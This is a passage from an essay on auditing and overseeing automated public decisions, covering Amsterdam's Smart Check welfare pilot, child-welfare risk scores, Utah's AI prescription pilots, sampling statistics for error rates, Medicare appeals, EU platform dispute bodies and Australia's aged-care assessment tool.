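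Sceptics can cite Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, which concludes that the city followed every piece of advice about responsible AI and the system still failed. The people it would affect had objected more than a year before the pilot, but the city went ahead without them. Elected councillors learned about the pilot in the month it was due to start, and nobody asked them to vote on it.

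But Amsterdam found the bias by monitoring its own pilot. It had decided beforehand that the model must be fair and must outperform the caseworkers, and it measured both. An official with the power to end the project did so after a few months and 1,600 applications. Australia's Robodebt scheme, by contrast, lasted for years. Amsterdam is a success for a particular kind of oversight, in which the trial is small, the test results have consequences, and the person who reads them answers to elected politicians.

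The approvals before the pilot failed, which is a problem for Green's alternative. If councillors had voted in March 2023, they would have seen that the model had passed a bias test and was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in an internal test, and they might well have approved it. Hilde Weerts, interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. If she is right, no review before launch can replace monitoring afterwards. Green does ask agencies to plan for such monitoring, but the public vote he proposes comes before there is anything to monitor.

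Stopping an algorithm can give false comfort if people then stop examining what replaces it. The Participation Council was right to distrust Smart Check, but abandoning it did not make Amsterdam's welfare process fair. The city went back to its caseworkers, who by the city's own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Council, said its members had always considered the old process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

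The sceptics have one objection that is hard to answer, which is that a committee may never question what an algorithm is built to find. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A committee that audits Smart Check's flags and adjusts its threshold could work for ten years without asking this, because its samples contain only people who applied. Somebody has to ask whether the city is looking for the right thing, and unless the committee's terms assign it that job, its members will reasonably assume it isn't theirs.

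### Call screeners and wrong scores

Green acknowledges a well-known exception to his claim that people can't correct algorithms. In August 2016 the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing its call screeners a score from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children in each report. The screeners decided whether to send an investigator. If the model's score for the risk of removal from the home was 18 or more, the software marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close it. A technical fault then caused some of the data behind the scores to appear as zeros, so some screeners saw the wrong score.

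*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the screeners' decisions with what the scores should have been. Screeners sent investigators in 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, and in 57% of those the software had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. Investigators then found grounds to offer services in more than half of the underestimated cases they visited, compared with 15% of the others they visited.

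The screeners clearly did not follow the score blindly, but 57% is still most of the wrongly marked families, and they adjusted little for most other scores that were too high. The "correct" score is also only what the model would have produced without the fault, and the model may be wrong about a family even when it works.

The screeners had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had heard or read the original report, and they could look up the family's records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to do the job before the software arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would do as well.

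The screeners also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. Their good decisions on single cases kept some children safer but also made the fault less visible. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have noticed it if the software had displayed the data behind each score. A committee that looked at all the overrides together could have seen that screeners kept disagreeing with the software about families whose records it had filled with zeros.

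### Later evidence

Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) also analyzed the same county in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. They found that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the screeners did when they used it, and the finding held when the county supplied updated data.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the best evidence, a randomised trial in another US county. Teams of about five social workers decided which of 4,681 reports to investigate, and for a randomly chosen subset they could also consult a risk score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children in that subset, although the teams investigated the same share of reports overall. The workers did not simply follow the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that seeing it prompted them to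 consider things it did not measure, such as a recent change in the family.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial could not include a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The score improved equity more in larger teams. That is encouraging for committees, since most of the research Green cites is about individuals.

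Other recent work is less favourable. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people who monitored an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges often override algorithms and that, in one study of only 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. According to the review, good studies in the field are scarce.

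Explanations may help more than Green expected if they give people a reason to doubt an AI's recommendation. The explanations that Green criticises mostly justify the recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made parole decisions alone, with an AI's advice, and with that advice plus a picture of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The warning about bias made their decisions fairer.

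The child protection results come from places where a person considered every report, with the score as one more piece of information, so they are not evidence about the applications that the hypothetical agency's software decides alone.

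## What a sample of decisions can show

What the committee at the hypothetical benefits agency learns from its January audit depends on which files it samples, how many, and whether those files contain the right answer.

### Drawing rejections separately

The simplest method is to draw 1,000 files, with every application equally likely to be selected. The committee would get about 700 automatic approvals, 200 deferred applications and 100 automatic rejections. If 5 of the 100 rejected applicants turn out to qualify, the best estimate is that 5% of automatic rejections are wrongful, which amounts to 500 people a year.

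A different sample of 100 files would probably have given a different error rate. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of audits. For 5 errors in 100 files, the interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. If the agency rejects 10,000 people a year, between 160 and 1,130 of those rejections may be wrong.

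If the committee instead draws 400 rejections and finds 20 errors, the estimate is still 5%, but the interval narrows to between 3.1% and 7.6%, or 310 to 760 people. Four times as many files make the interval about half as wide, so halving it again would take 1,600 files.

The committee can review 400 rejections without reading more than 1,000 files if it draws only 300 approvals and 300 deferrals. Its estimate of the error rate among approvals is then less precise. Fourteen errors in 700 approvals would give an interval from 1.1% to 3.3%, while 6 in 300 would give one from 0.7% to 4.3%. This loss of precision is usually acceptable, because wrongful approvals are more likely to come to light in other ways.

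With unequal samples, the committee has to weight each error by the number of decisions that file represents. Suppose the reviewers also find 15 errors among the 300 deferred applications, bringing the total to 41. Each rejection in the sample represents 25 rejections at the agency, each deferred application about 67, and each approval about 233. The weighted totals are 500 errors among rejections, 1,000 among deferrals and 1,400 among approvals, which together make up 2.9% of the year's decisions. Dividing the 41 errors by the 1,000 files in the sample would give 4.1%.

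Even 400 rejections may be too few for the committee's September decision, because only about 80 of them will have scores between 0.80 and 0.85. If 14 of those 80 qualified, the committee would estimate that 350 of the 2,000 people in that band did, with an interval of roughly 200 to 550. A committee that expects to argue about a threshold should draw extra files from just above it. It could also draw extra files for seasonal workers, but only once somebody suspects that the software misreads their income.

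### When reviewers find nothing wrong

An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove there are none. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly drawn files are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, which is 3% after 100 clean files and 0.6% after 500.

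A medical pilot in Utah uses numbers of this size. Bruce (2026) reported in October, in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, that the state had let the company Nolla Health use AI to write initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments such as creams, and only to adults whose acne isn't severe.

ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the stages. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve each prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the AI passed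 to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes daily reviews followed by a weekly sample. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the company's description.

If the doctors agree with all of the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be fairly confident that doctors would object to no more than about 3% of prescriptions for similar patients. After 500 reviews without an objection, the figure would be 0.6%, which is good evidence that the AI seldom makes a mistake that a doctor can see. But if 50,000 people later used the app, 0.6% would be 300 people.

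Five hundred clean reviews would provide little evidence about rare, serious harm. If one prescription in 1,000 hurt somebody badly, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such case among the first 500. The bound also holds only if later patients resemble the early ones, and people who sign up for a new app in its first weeks may not be typical. A doctor's agreement doesn't rule out an error either, especially if the doctor works from the same photographs and answers as the AI. If a patient has forgotten to mention a drug she takes, they can both make the same mistake.

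To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the state applied the agreement test to 100 prescriptions, five disagreements would be acceptable, and the true disagreement rate could be above 11%, as with the agency's rejections. An AI that doctors would contradict 8% of the time would still pass about 18% of such tests. This would be a poor test for a heart drug, but the risk is tolerable for acne cream, especially since a severe adverse event must be reported to the regulators within 24 hours and sends every prescription back to doctors for review.

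Utah demands more of Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions and must hand patients to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or mania. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% on the first 250 requests, which a doctor reviews in advance, and above 99% on the next 1,000. Nine disagreements in those 1,000 would meet the second requirement and put the upper limit on the true disagreement rate at about 1.7%.

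The state also had to deal with the problem of proportional samples in its agreement with Doctronic, another company whose AI renews prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, even if only ten were for one group of drugs. Ten reviews without an error could not have ruled out an error rate as high as 26% in that group. The state changed the agreement to require 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, but the state says on its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that it needs more time before drawing firm conclusions.

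The 10% sample in Nolla's third stage is harder to defend, because how much an audit can show depends mainly on the number of files reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the total. If the AI writes 20,000 prescriptions in a month, a doctor will review 2,000, which is ample. But if it writes 50, the doctor will review only five, and finding no errors in five files is compatible with an error rate of 45%. It would be better to require a minimum number of files than a minimum percentage.

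In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen objects to Utah's earlier pilots on the grounds that human review becomes episodic rather than continuous. A good random sample can measure an error rate without anybody reading every file, so the objection isn't persuasive as a complaint about measurement. It is correct about protection, though, because an accurate estimate doesn't help a patient whose bad prescription is in the 90% that nobody reads.

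### Outcomes that nobody sees

The agency can at least find out whether its decisions were right. The fruit packer's income in February was already determined when the software rejected her, so a reviewer with all her payslips can establish whether it was low enough. Decisions about loans and bail are harder to check, because the right decision depends on what a person would have done later.

A fresh review can't solve the problem of selective labels in lending or bail decisions, because no file shows whether a refused borrower would have repaid or whether a jailed defendant would have come back for trial.

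Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same risk score. A judge releases 600 of them, and 60 of those, or 10%, fail to appear. The rate for all defendants with this score may differ, because the judge chose whom to release, perhaps favoring those with steady jobs or relatives in the courtroom, which the score may not include. The other 400 could have missed court much more often. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the 400 would have missed court, to 46%, if all of them would have, and checking the 600 outcomes more carefully doesn't narrow that range.

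A court that assigns cases to judges at random can estimate how some of the defendants a strict judge detains would have behaved if released. Suppose two judges each get 1,000 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 600, of whom 60 fail to appear, and the other releases 800, of whom 100 fail to appear. If the second judge releases everyone the stricter judge would release, plus 200 more, then those 200 account for 40 of the failures, a rate of 20%. Nobody is detained for the sake of the comparison, because the judges would have disagreed anyway. But the estimate depends on the two judges ranking defendants in much the same way, and it gives no information about the 200 people whom both would detain.

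### Reviewing the file again

For benefits decisions, the natural remedy is the fresh review the committee already carries out. It works only if the reviewer can get evidence the software lacked, such as the fruit packer's other payslips.

So reviewers have to contact some applicants, but a woman who never complained may not want an official asking for her bank statements months after a refusal. If 100 of the 400 rejected applicants don't reply, the committee knows as little about them as the court knows about its jailed defendants. Privacy rules can also prevent contact. Utah's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows outside auditors to have data on individual patients only after the company has removed their identities. This protects the patients, but it also means an auditor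 can't phone one of them to ask whether the cream burned her skin.

If the review finds 20 wrongly rejected people among 400, the agency should pay those 20. It will also know that about 480 others were wrongly rejected, but not who they are, so it should at least look for applicants who resemble the 20 before it treats the audit as finished. When the review finds a wrongful approval, a person who applied honestly may face a demand for repayment only because her file was sampled. If the law gives the agency a choice, it should decide before the audit whether to pursue such debts.

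### Approving a few people at random

A lender can estimate how often applicants just below its approval threshold would default by approving a random sample of them. If it approves 200 and 30 default, the default rate for that group is probably between 10% and 21%. The lender can compare that range with the default rate at which its loans break even and adjust its threshold accordingly.

The lender has to choose the 200 applicants at random. If loan officers pick them, they will choose people who seem reliable, and the lender will again have outcomes only for a favoured group. Applicants can have different chances of being chosen, as long as the lender records those probabilities and weights the outcomes to match. For example, it might approve one in ten applicants close to the threshold and one in a hundred further away, then give each applicant in the second group ten times the weight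 of one in the first.

The ethical objection is that the lender experiments on its customers. Two people with the same score apply on the same day, and one gets a loan because of a random number. This seems less troubling given that the lender would otherwise have refused both. The stronger objection is that borrowers who default may end up worse off than if the lender had refused them. Keeping the loans small and limiting the draw to people near the threshold reduces this harm, but also limits what the lender can learn. For example, two hundred loans to people just below the threshold provide no evidence about people far below it.

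The remedy is hard to apply to public decisions. A benefits agency usually has no legal power to pay people it believes don't qualify, so it would need a law allowing the experiment. In bail cases, a lottery to release some defendants whom the judge would otherwise detain might free someone who then hurts a stranger. It also conflicts with the principle that each defendant gets a decision based on his own circumstances. A lottery that detained people the judge would otherwise release would be indefensible.

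### Reserving cases for people

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), the legal scholars David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho propose a remedy that agencies could adopt more easily, called "prospective benchmarking". An agency that starts using an AI tool would still decide a random group of cases without it, then compare them with the cases decided using the tool. Their example is Insight, software that the US Social Security Administration uses to flag errors in draft disability decisions. The agency would switch Insight off for some randomly chosen cases and see whether those decisions came out better or worse.

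Random choice makes the comparison informative. Social Security had tried to evaluate another method, grouping similar cases together, by comparing branches that volunteered to use it with branches that refused. Engstrom and Ho point out that the branches that volunteered may simply have had more committed managers.

At the invented benefits agency, staff might decide 1,000 randomly chosen applications without seeing a score. The software would otherwise have decided about 800 of these on its own, so the extra work is 4% of the current caseload. If the agency also records what the software would have decided, a panel can read the files where the staff's decision and the software's differ. The panel would learn about the caseworkers' mistakes as well as the software's, which matters because software that makes errors may still be better than the staff.

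Engstrom and Ho expect other benefits. New reserved cases keep arriving, so they can reveal drift. An agency that can't inspect its contractor's code can still hold the contractor to a performance standard. Staff who regularly decide cases unaided also keep that skill, which the agency will need if it ever has to switch the software off.

Engstrom and Ho acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. A reviewer who has spent years with Insight may look only for the kinds of error that Insight flags, even when it is switched off. The reviewer and the software will then agree because they miss the same errors. Engstrom and Ho propose including reviewers with long experience from before the software, but this becomes less effective every year as those people retire.

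Reviewers may also want a particular result. A reviewer who fears for her job might search the reserved files unusually hard to make the software look bad, while one who favors the software might decide them exactly as she expects it would. Engstrom and Ho suggest reviewing in teams, which makes it harder for one person to skew the result. They also think the errors found by an overzealous reviewer can help improve the software.

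Applicants in the reserved group wait for a caseworker, while others get an answer from software in seconds. If the tool is better than the staff, some applicants in the group will also get worse decisions. This is hard to call unfair while nobody knows whether the tool is better. Once there is strong evidence that the tool is better, the agency should shrink the group but not abolish it, because drift could make the evidence out of date.

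For loans and bail, reserving cases for human decision only partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Loan officers will approve some people the software would have refused, and the lender will see whether they repay. But the officers will also refuse people, and the lender won't learn whether those people would have repaid.

In the United States, Congress or the president could require benchmarking, or courts could strike down decisions made with tools that an agency had never benchmarked. Agencies could also benchmark their tools voluntarily, but Engstrom and Ho doubt that many would, because an agency gains more from advertising a tool's successes than from looking for its failures. They cite Sunnyvale, a California city that President Clinton praised in the 1990s for measuring its own performance. When its overall score fell, the city changed the weights, and when that didn't help,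 it abandoned the score.

Engstrom and Ho also consider an oversight board inside the agency that would review AI tools and recommend changes. Its members would include senior staff, academics and groups such as disability advocates. They see several advantages but worry that the board would have too little information about how the tools work in practice. The two proposals complement each other, since the reserved cases would give the board evidence beyond the agency's own assurances. Engstrom and Ho leave open how many cases to reserve, how often, and who would decide to withdraw a tool that performed badly.

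### Auditing the deferrals

The 20,000 applications that the invented agency passes to caseworkers need a different audit, because a correct decision that takes six months can still do harm. The agency has the dates for every application, so it can measure waiting times without a sample, but it has to include the people who are still waiting. Suppose caseworkers have decided 18,000 applications after an average of 30 days, and the other 2,000 applicants have already waited 120 days. The average for finished cases is 30 days, while the average for all applicants is 39 days and still rising.

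An audit that samples only decided cases misses applicants who gave up, as many people may have done after failing the US Social Security Administration's telephone security check. The committee should therefore sample abandoned applications separately and ask some of the applicants why they stopped.

The committee needs to know how often caseworkers wrongly approved or wrongly refused the cases they decided. Reviewers shouldn't see the first decision, the score or the caseworker's notes, because a person who knows that a colleague refused an application may look for reasons to agree. Mixing deferred files with automatic approvals and rejections also helps, because reviewers then can't guess the outcome from the pile a file came in.

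The committee can measure how much seeing the first decision influences reviewers. It might split 400 deferred files at random and show reviewers the first decision in only half of them. If they report 4 errors in those 200 files and 16 in the other 200, the first decision is probably influencing them. In that case, an agency that let its reviewers see every first decision would have reported about a quarter of the error rate that independent reviewers would have found.

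### How often reviewers disagree

All of these calculations treat the second decision as the right one, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 20 of the 400 rejections in the January sample are wrongful. The reviewers catch 18 of them, but they also wrongly object to 3% of the other 380, which adds about 11. They will report about 29 errors, or 7.3%, when the true figure is 5%. Reading more files won't correct this overestimate, because the reviewers will make the same kinds of mistakes in every batch.

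According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI, along with a measured rate of disagreement among the reviewers themselves. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations. That result is mediocre if two doctors agree with each other 99% of the time, but if they agree only 90% of the time, it is either impressive or a sign that doctors approve whatever the AI suggests. The first stage of Nolla's pilot could show which interpretation is right, because two doctors independently review every prescription.

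American disability benefits provide large-scale figures on how officials judge each other's work. State agencies decide who counts as disabled, and federal staff review about half of the approvals before anybody is paid. People make the decisions at both levels. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable State Disability Determinations* covers 354,496 approvals reviewed in fiscal year 2024. Federal staff returned 14,616 of them (4.1%) to the states as deficient.

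A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the applicant should have been refused. The Social Security Administration expected 5,707 of the returned approvals to become denials, which is 39% of those returned and 1.6% of those reviewed. It also estimated that about 45% of these denials would be overturned on appeal, leaving 3,143, or 0.9% of the cases reviewed. The error rate among the reviewed approvals is therefore 4.1%, 1.6% or 0.9%, depending on whose judgment one treats as final.

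The Social Security Administration told Congress that reviewers found no deficiency in 98.3% of approvals under the main disability insurance programme. Yet reviewers returned 4.4% of the approvals they reviewed in that programme as deficient. The 98.3% matches the share of decisions whose outcome the agency did not expect to change. A committee that publishes an error rate should say whether it counts every decision returned as deficient or only those whose outcome it expects to change.

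The federal reviewers cannot avoid knowing the first decision, because they review cases that a state official has approved. This could make them too ready to agree or, since their job is to find unjustified approvals, too ready to object.

### What the disability reviews leave out

Federal law specifies which decisions these reviewers must check. Section 221 of the Social Security Act, which appears on the Social Security Administration's *Disability Determinations* page, requires the agency to review at least half of favourable decisions on disability insurance applications before they take effect, choosing, as far as it can, those most likely to be wrong. A 2005 law requires similar reviews for adults in Supplemental Security Income, a programme for people with little income. The agency may also review denials, but the law sets no minimum.

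The 2024 reviews cost $74 million, including appeals, and the agency expects them to save $919 million over the applicants' lifetimes, or about $12 for every dollar spent. They are less useful for measuring accuracy, because the reviewers concentrated on doubtful cases and didn't look at 336,677 of the year's approvals. The 1.6% can't be applied to those approvals. Their rate is probably lower, but only a random sample of them could show how much lower.

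Before 1990, the law required the agency to review 65% of favourable decisions but didn't require it to pick the doubtful ones, according to the notes to the US Code on the website CustomsMobile. Congress then accepted review of a smaller share in return for a better chance of catching mistakes. That is sensible if the purpose is to stop unjustified payments, but an agency that wants to know its error rate also needs a random sample.

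The larger omission is the people whom the states refused. A state official who wrongly approves an applicant has a fair chance of hearing about it from a federal reviewer, but the law doesn't similarly ensure that anyone will notice if she wrongly refuses one, unless the applicant appeals. The Social Security Administration suggests that feedback from its reviews may make state officials more thorough and accurate. That is plausible, but the arrangement also gives an undecided official a reason to refuse.

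The agency's savings figure has the same bias, because it counts only approvals that reviewers turn into lasting denials. An audit of denials would therefore show no savings, however good it was.

Such an audit wouldn't need to be large. The 2024 reviews cost about $170 each before appeals, so a random sample of 1,000 denials would cost about $170,000. Even if gathering new medical evidence made each review ten times as expensive, the audit would cost $1.7 million, about 2% of what the government spent checking approvals. If reviewers found that 50 of the 1,000 people were disabled after all, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 3.7% to 6.5%, which is precise enough for Congress to decide whether refusals need the same protection as approvals.

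## What complaints and extreme cases add

A random sample of refusals can show how often an agency is wrong, but it will usually miss a fault that affects only a few people. Suppose the invented benefits agency's software wrongly rejects 20 people a year because their employers paid them twice in the month it checked. The committee reads a random 400 of the 10,000 automatic rejections. It must see at least two of these 20 files to suspect a common cause, and the chance of that is about 19%. If each of the 20 people has a one in five chance of complaining, the chance that at least two complain is 93%.

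Complaints also bring in facts that the file lacks. If the agency has credited a woman with the wages of somebody who shares her name, a reviewer who reads the same record will reach the same decision as the software. The woman will spot the mistake at once, as long as the refusal letter includes the figure.

Other complaints concern situations that nobody planned for. A man takes in two grandchildren in May, but the agency's rules count only children who have lived with the applicant since January. The software applies the rule correctly, so an auditor who compares decisions with the rules will find no error. The man still has three people to feed on one person's benefit, and the agency may not think about the rule until he complains.

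The number of complaints is a poor guide to the number of errors, though. People complain if they suspect a mistake, know where to write and think it worth the trouble. If the agency starts printing a phone number on its refusal letters, complaints may double even though the software hasn't changed.

### Four million refusals by Medicare insurers

Medicare Advantage insurers, whose internal committees approve the criteria for refusing care, must also report how many patients appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) analyses these reports. Of 52.8 million requests for prior authorisation in 2024, the insurers refused 4.1 million (7.7%) in whole or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed. Some insurers use AI to review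 requests, but the figures don't separate refusals by software from refusals by staff.

Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed 80.7% of those, which is 9.3% of all refusals. The share of all refusals that were wrong is not necessarily 80.7%, because the appeals data don't show how many of the other refusals would have been reversed on appeal. If everyone had appealed, insurers would have reversed somewhere between 9.3% of the year's refusals (about 380,000), if none of the additional appeals had succeeded, and 97.8% (about 4 million), if all of them had.

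Some patients don't appeal because their doctor tells them they have no case, and others because they are too ill to fight an insurer. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the original request, since, as KFF points out, the doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal. The patient waited in either case, but a better form would address missing paperwork, whereas a bad criterion has to be replaced.

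Comparisons between insurers are just as unreliable. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the refusals that patients appealed and Kaiser reversed 51.0%, but these figures don't show that Kaiser was more accurate. Kaiser's patients appealed only 1.6% of refusals, so the share it would have reversed if everyone had appealed could be anything from 0.8% to 99.2%. Centene's figure is still a good reason to review its files, because an insurer that reverses nearly every refusal patients appeal is either asking for the wrong documents or applying the wrong test.

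Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In 2022, patients or suppliers appealed only 1.5% of its refusals of certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of refusals and won 26.3% of those appeals. This difference would be expected if only people with strong cases appeal where appeals are rare. Hospital outpatient services don't fit the pattern, because refusals were appealed less often than for ambulance transport (6.6%) but the appeals also succeeded less often (22.2%).

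A modest random sample of unappealed refusals would let a committee estimate the share of all refusals that should be reversed, which it can't do from appeals alone, even hundreds of thousands of them. Suppose independent doctors reviewed 400 of these unappealed refusals, gathered any missing documents, and found that 60 (15%) should be reversed. Adding these to the successful appeals would put the share for all refusals at about 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 20% to 26%.

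The appeals could help find the causes only if the insurers sort them by treatment. The government has collected totals for each insurance contract, which can't show whether the reversals cluster in, say, nursing home stays. It is running a pilot in 2026 to collect figures by plan and by service, and expects to extend the requirement to all plans in 2027.

### Europe's dispute bodies

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lets social media users in the European Union take a dispute with a platform to an independent body. The platform pays most of the cost. Nine of these bodies are certified, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the five authors work for User Rights, one of the bodies, and the other three work for a company that sells moderation software, so they have reasons to think well of the system.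 The bodies do one of the committee's four jobs, hearing complaints, and their decisions don't bind the platforms. They review decisions made by both software and people.

Appeals Centre Europe decided 10,285 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It reviewed the content in 2,907 of them and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378 (72%), the platform didn't supply the content, so the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default.

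When a platform defaults, it has failed to cooperate, but its original decision may still have been right. If the Appeals Centre had been able to review every case, it could have found the platforms wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of them, where the upper figure counts every default as a mistake. Reviews were scarcest for suspended accounts, where the Centre had reviewed fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes. It overturned about a third of the suspensions it could review, well below its average rate.

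User Rights has the same problem. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and it decided nearly all of those in the user's favor. The platform lost 72.1% of the cases that received a substantive legal review.

Even the properly reviewed cases are unrepresentative, because campaign groups send disputes in bulk. One non-profit submitted hundreds about racist posts made during or after a single football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray. The Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it had started accepting complaints about Instagram and about suspended accounts in between, so the increase is weak evidence of whether moderation got worse.

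The bulk complaints have nevertheless been the most informative part of the system. DigiQ, a Slovak group that works on online safety, submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other minorities, mostly in Slovak. The Appeals Centre found that 84% of those it reviewed broke the platform's rules, and reports that the vast majority had either escaped automated filters or never been assessed. People who read Slovak found this weakness by looking for abuse. A random sample of the platform's European posts would probably have missed it, because few would be in Slovak and fewer still about Roma.

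Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use trends in these decisions to adjust their software's thresholds. The disputes can show that a filter handles Slovak badly, but they don't show which way to move its threshold. The Appeals Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave a post up and 52% of decisions to take one down. The first figure seems to support a stricter threshold and the second a more lenient one, but both are high because people on each side dispute the decisions they think are wrong.

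*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms' own appeal systems reversed around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. The outside bodies may judge decisions more strictly than the platforms do, or may attract users with better cases.

A platform may also change nothing after losing a dispute. User Rights reports that content ended up as it had recommended in almost 90% of cases on TikTok and around 13% on Meta's platforms. The Appeals Centre sent Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube more than 1,000 decisions on disputes brought by digiQ and two similar groups, and it knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

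### Australia's aged-care tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government-funded care older Australians can get at home. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets a level of funding and a priority. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the health department describes the algorithm as a set of fixed rules, not AI (the NDIS is the country's disability insurance scheme). The assessor can't change the result, even if she thinks it is clinically wrong. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the tool went live.

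According to emails released by the Australian Department of Health (2026), the legal reason is that officials who decide a person's level of care must use the method set out in the rules. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, wrote in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a reviewer handling a complaint, even at the appeal tribunal, could therefore only order another assessment and have the system decide again.

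People made 989 requests for review under the new tool, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finished with 606 of them. It had confirmed 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Applicants had withdrawn 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing, which leaves 65 that Liao doesn't account for. Those 132 decisions are 59% of the ones the department reviewed and ruled on, and 22% of all the requests it finished with. Neither percentage is an error rate for the tool, because most people it assessed never asked for a review.

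If Chaney is right that no reviewer can overrule the tool, the 132 people who succeeded probably did so because a review can correct the answers that go into it, and different answers can produce a different result. If so, a woman whose assessor wrote down that she could climb stairs when she can't has a remedy. A man whose answers are all correct, but whose illness the algorithm misjudges, will get the same result however many times he is assessed.

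Motor neurone disease can paralyse somebody within months, and the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent such cases were. On June 3, 2026 the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. The complaints led to this new rule, but it helps only people with that one disease. Patients with another fast-moving illness would have to make the same argument from the beginning.

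Even if assessors can't override the tool, the department could have every assessor record when she disagrees with it and why. A committee could then look for illnesses that kept appearing in those notes. There is a reasonable case against letting each assessor settle the funding alone. One opponent of a Senate bill to restore the override, quoted by Aged Care Insite, said such broad discretion could undermine fairness and slow down access. If two people with identical needs see different assessors, one may get thousands of dollars more than the other.

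The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on the tool on October 26, 2026, and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says the investigation didn't test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. The department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that those trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

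The Ombudsman wants the law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation. The government has instead promised a narrower route for exceptional circumstances and expects it to open in January 2027. Cases would go to the System Governor, the law's title for the head of the department, who could change the result. Until that route opens, the tool's result for any set of answers is final. An independent review of the algorithm is due in the first half of 2027.

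### Choosing and reading extreme cases

An assessor who thinks the tool has badly misjudged a patient has found an extreme case, and a committee needs a way to hear about it even if she doesn't persist. The invented agency's committee could write down in advance what counts as an extreme case. Severe harm might mean an eviction, a hospital admission or a death within 60 days of a refusal. Unusual facts might mean any value outside the range in the data that the agency used to build the software, such as a household of eleven. The committee could look for conflict with other evidence by collecting every decision that the software scored as nearly certain and a person later reversed.

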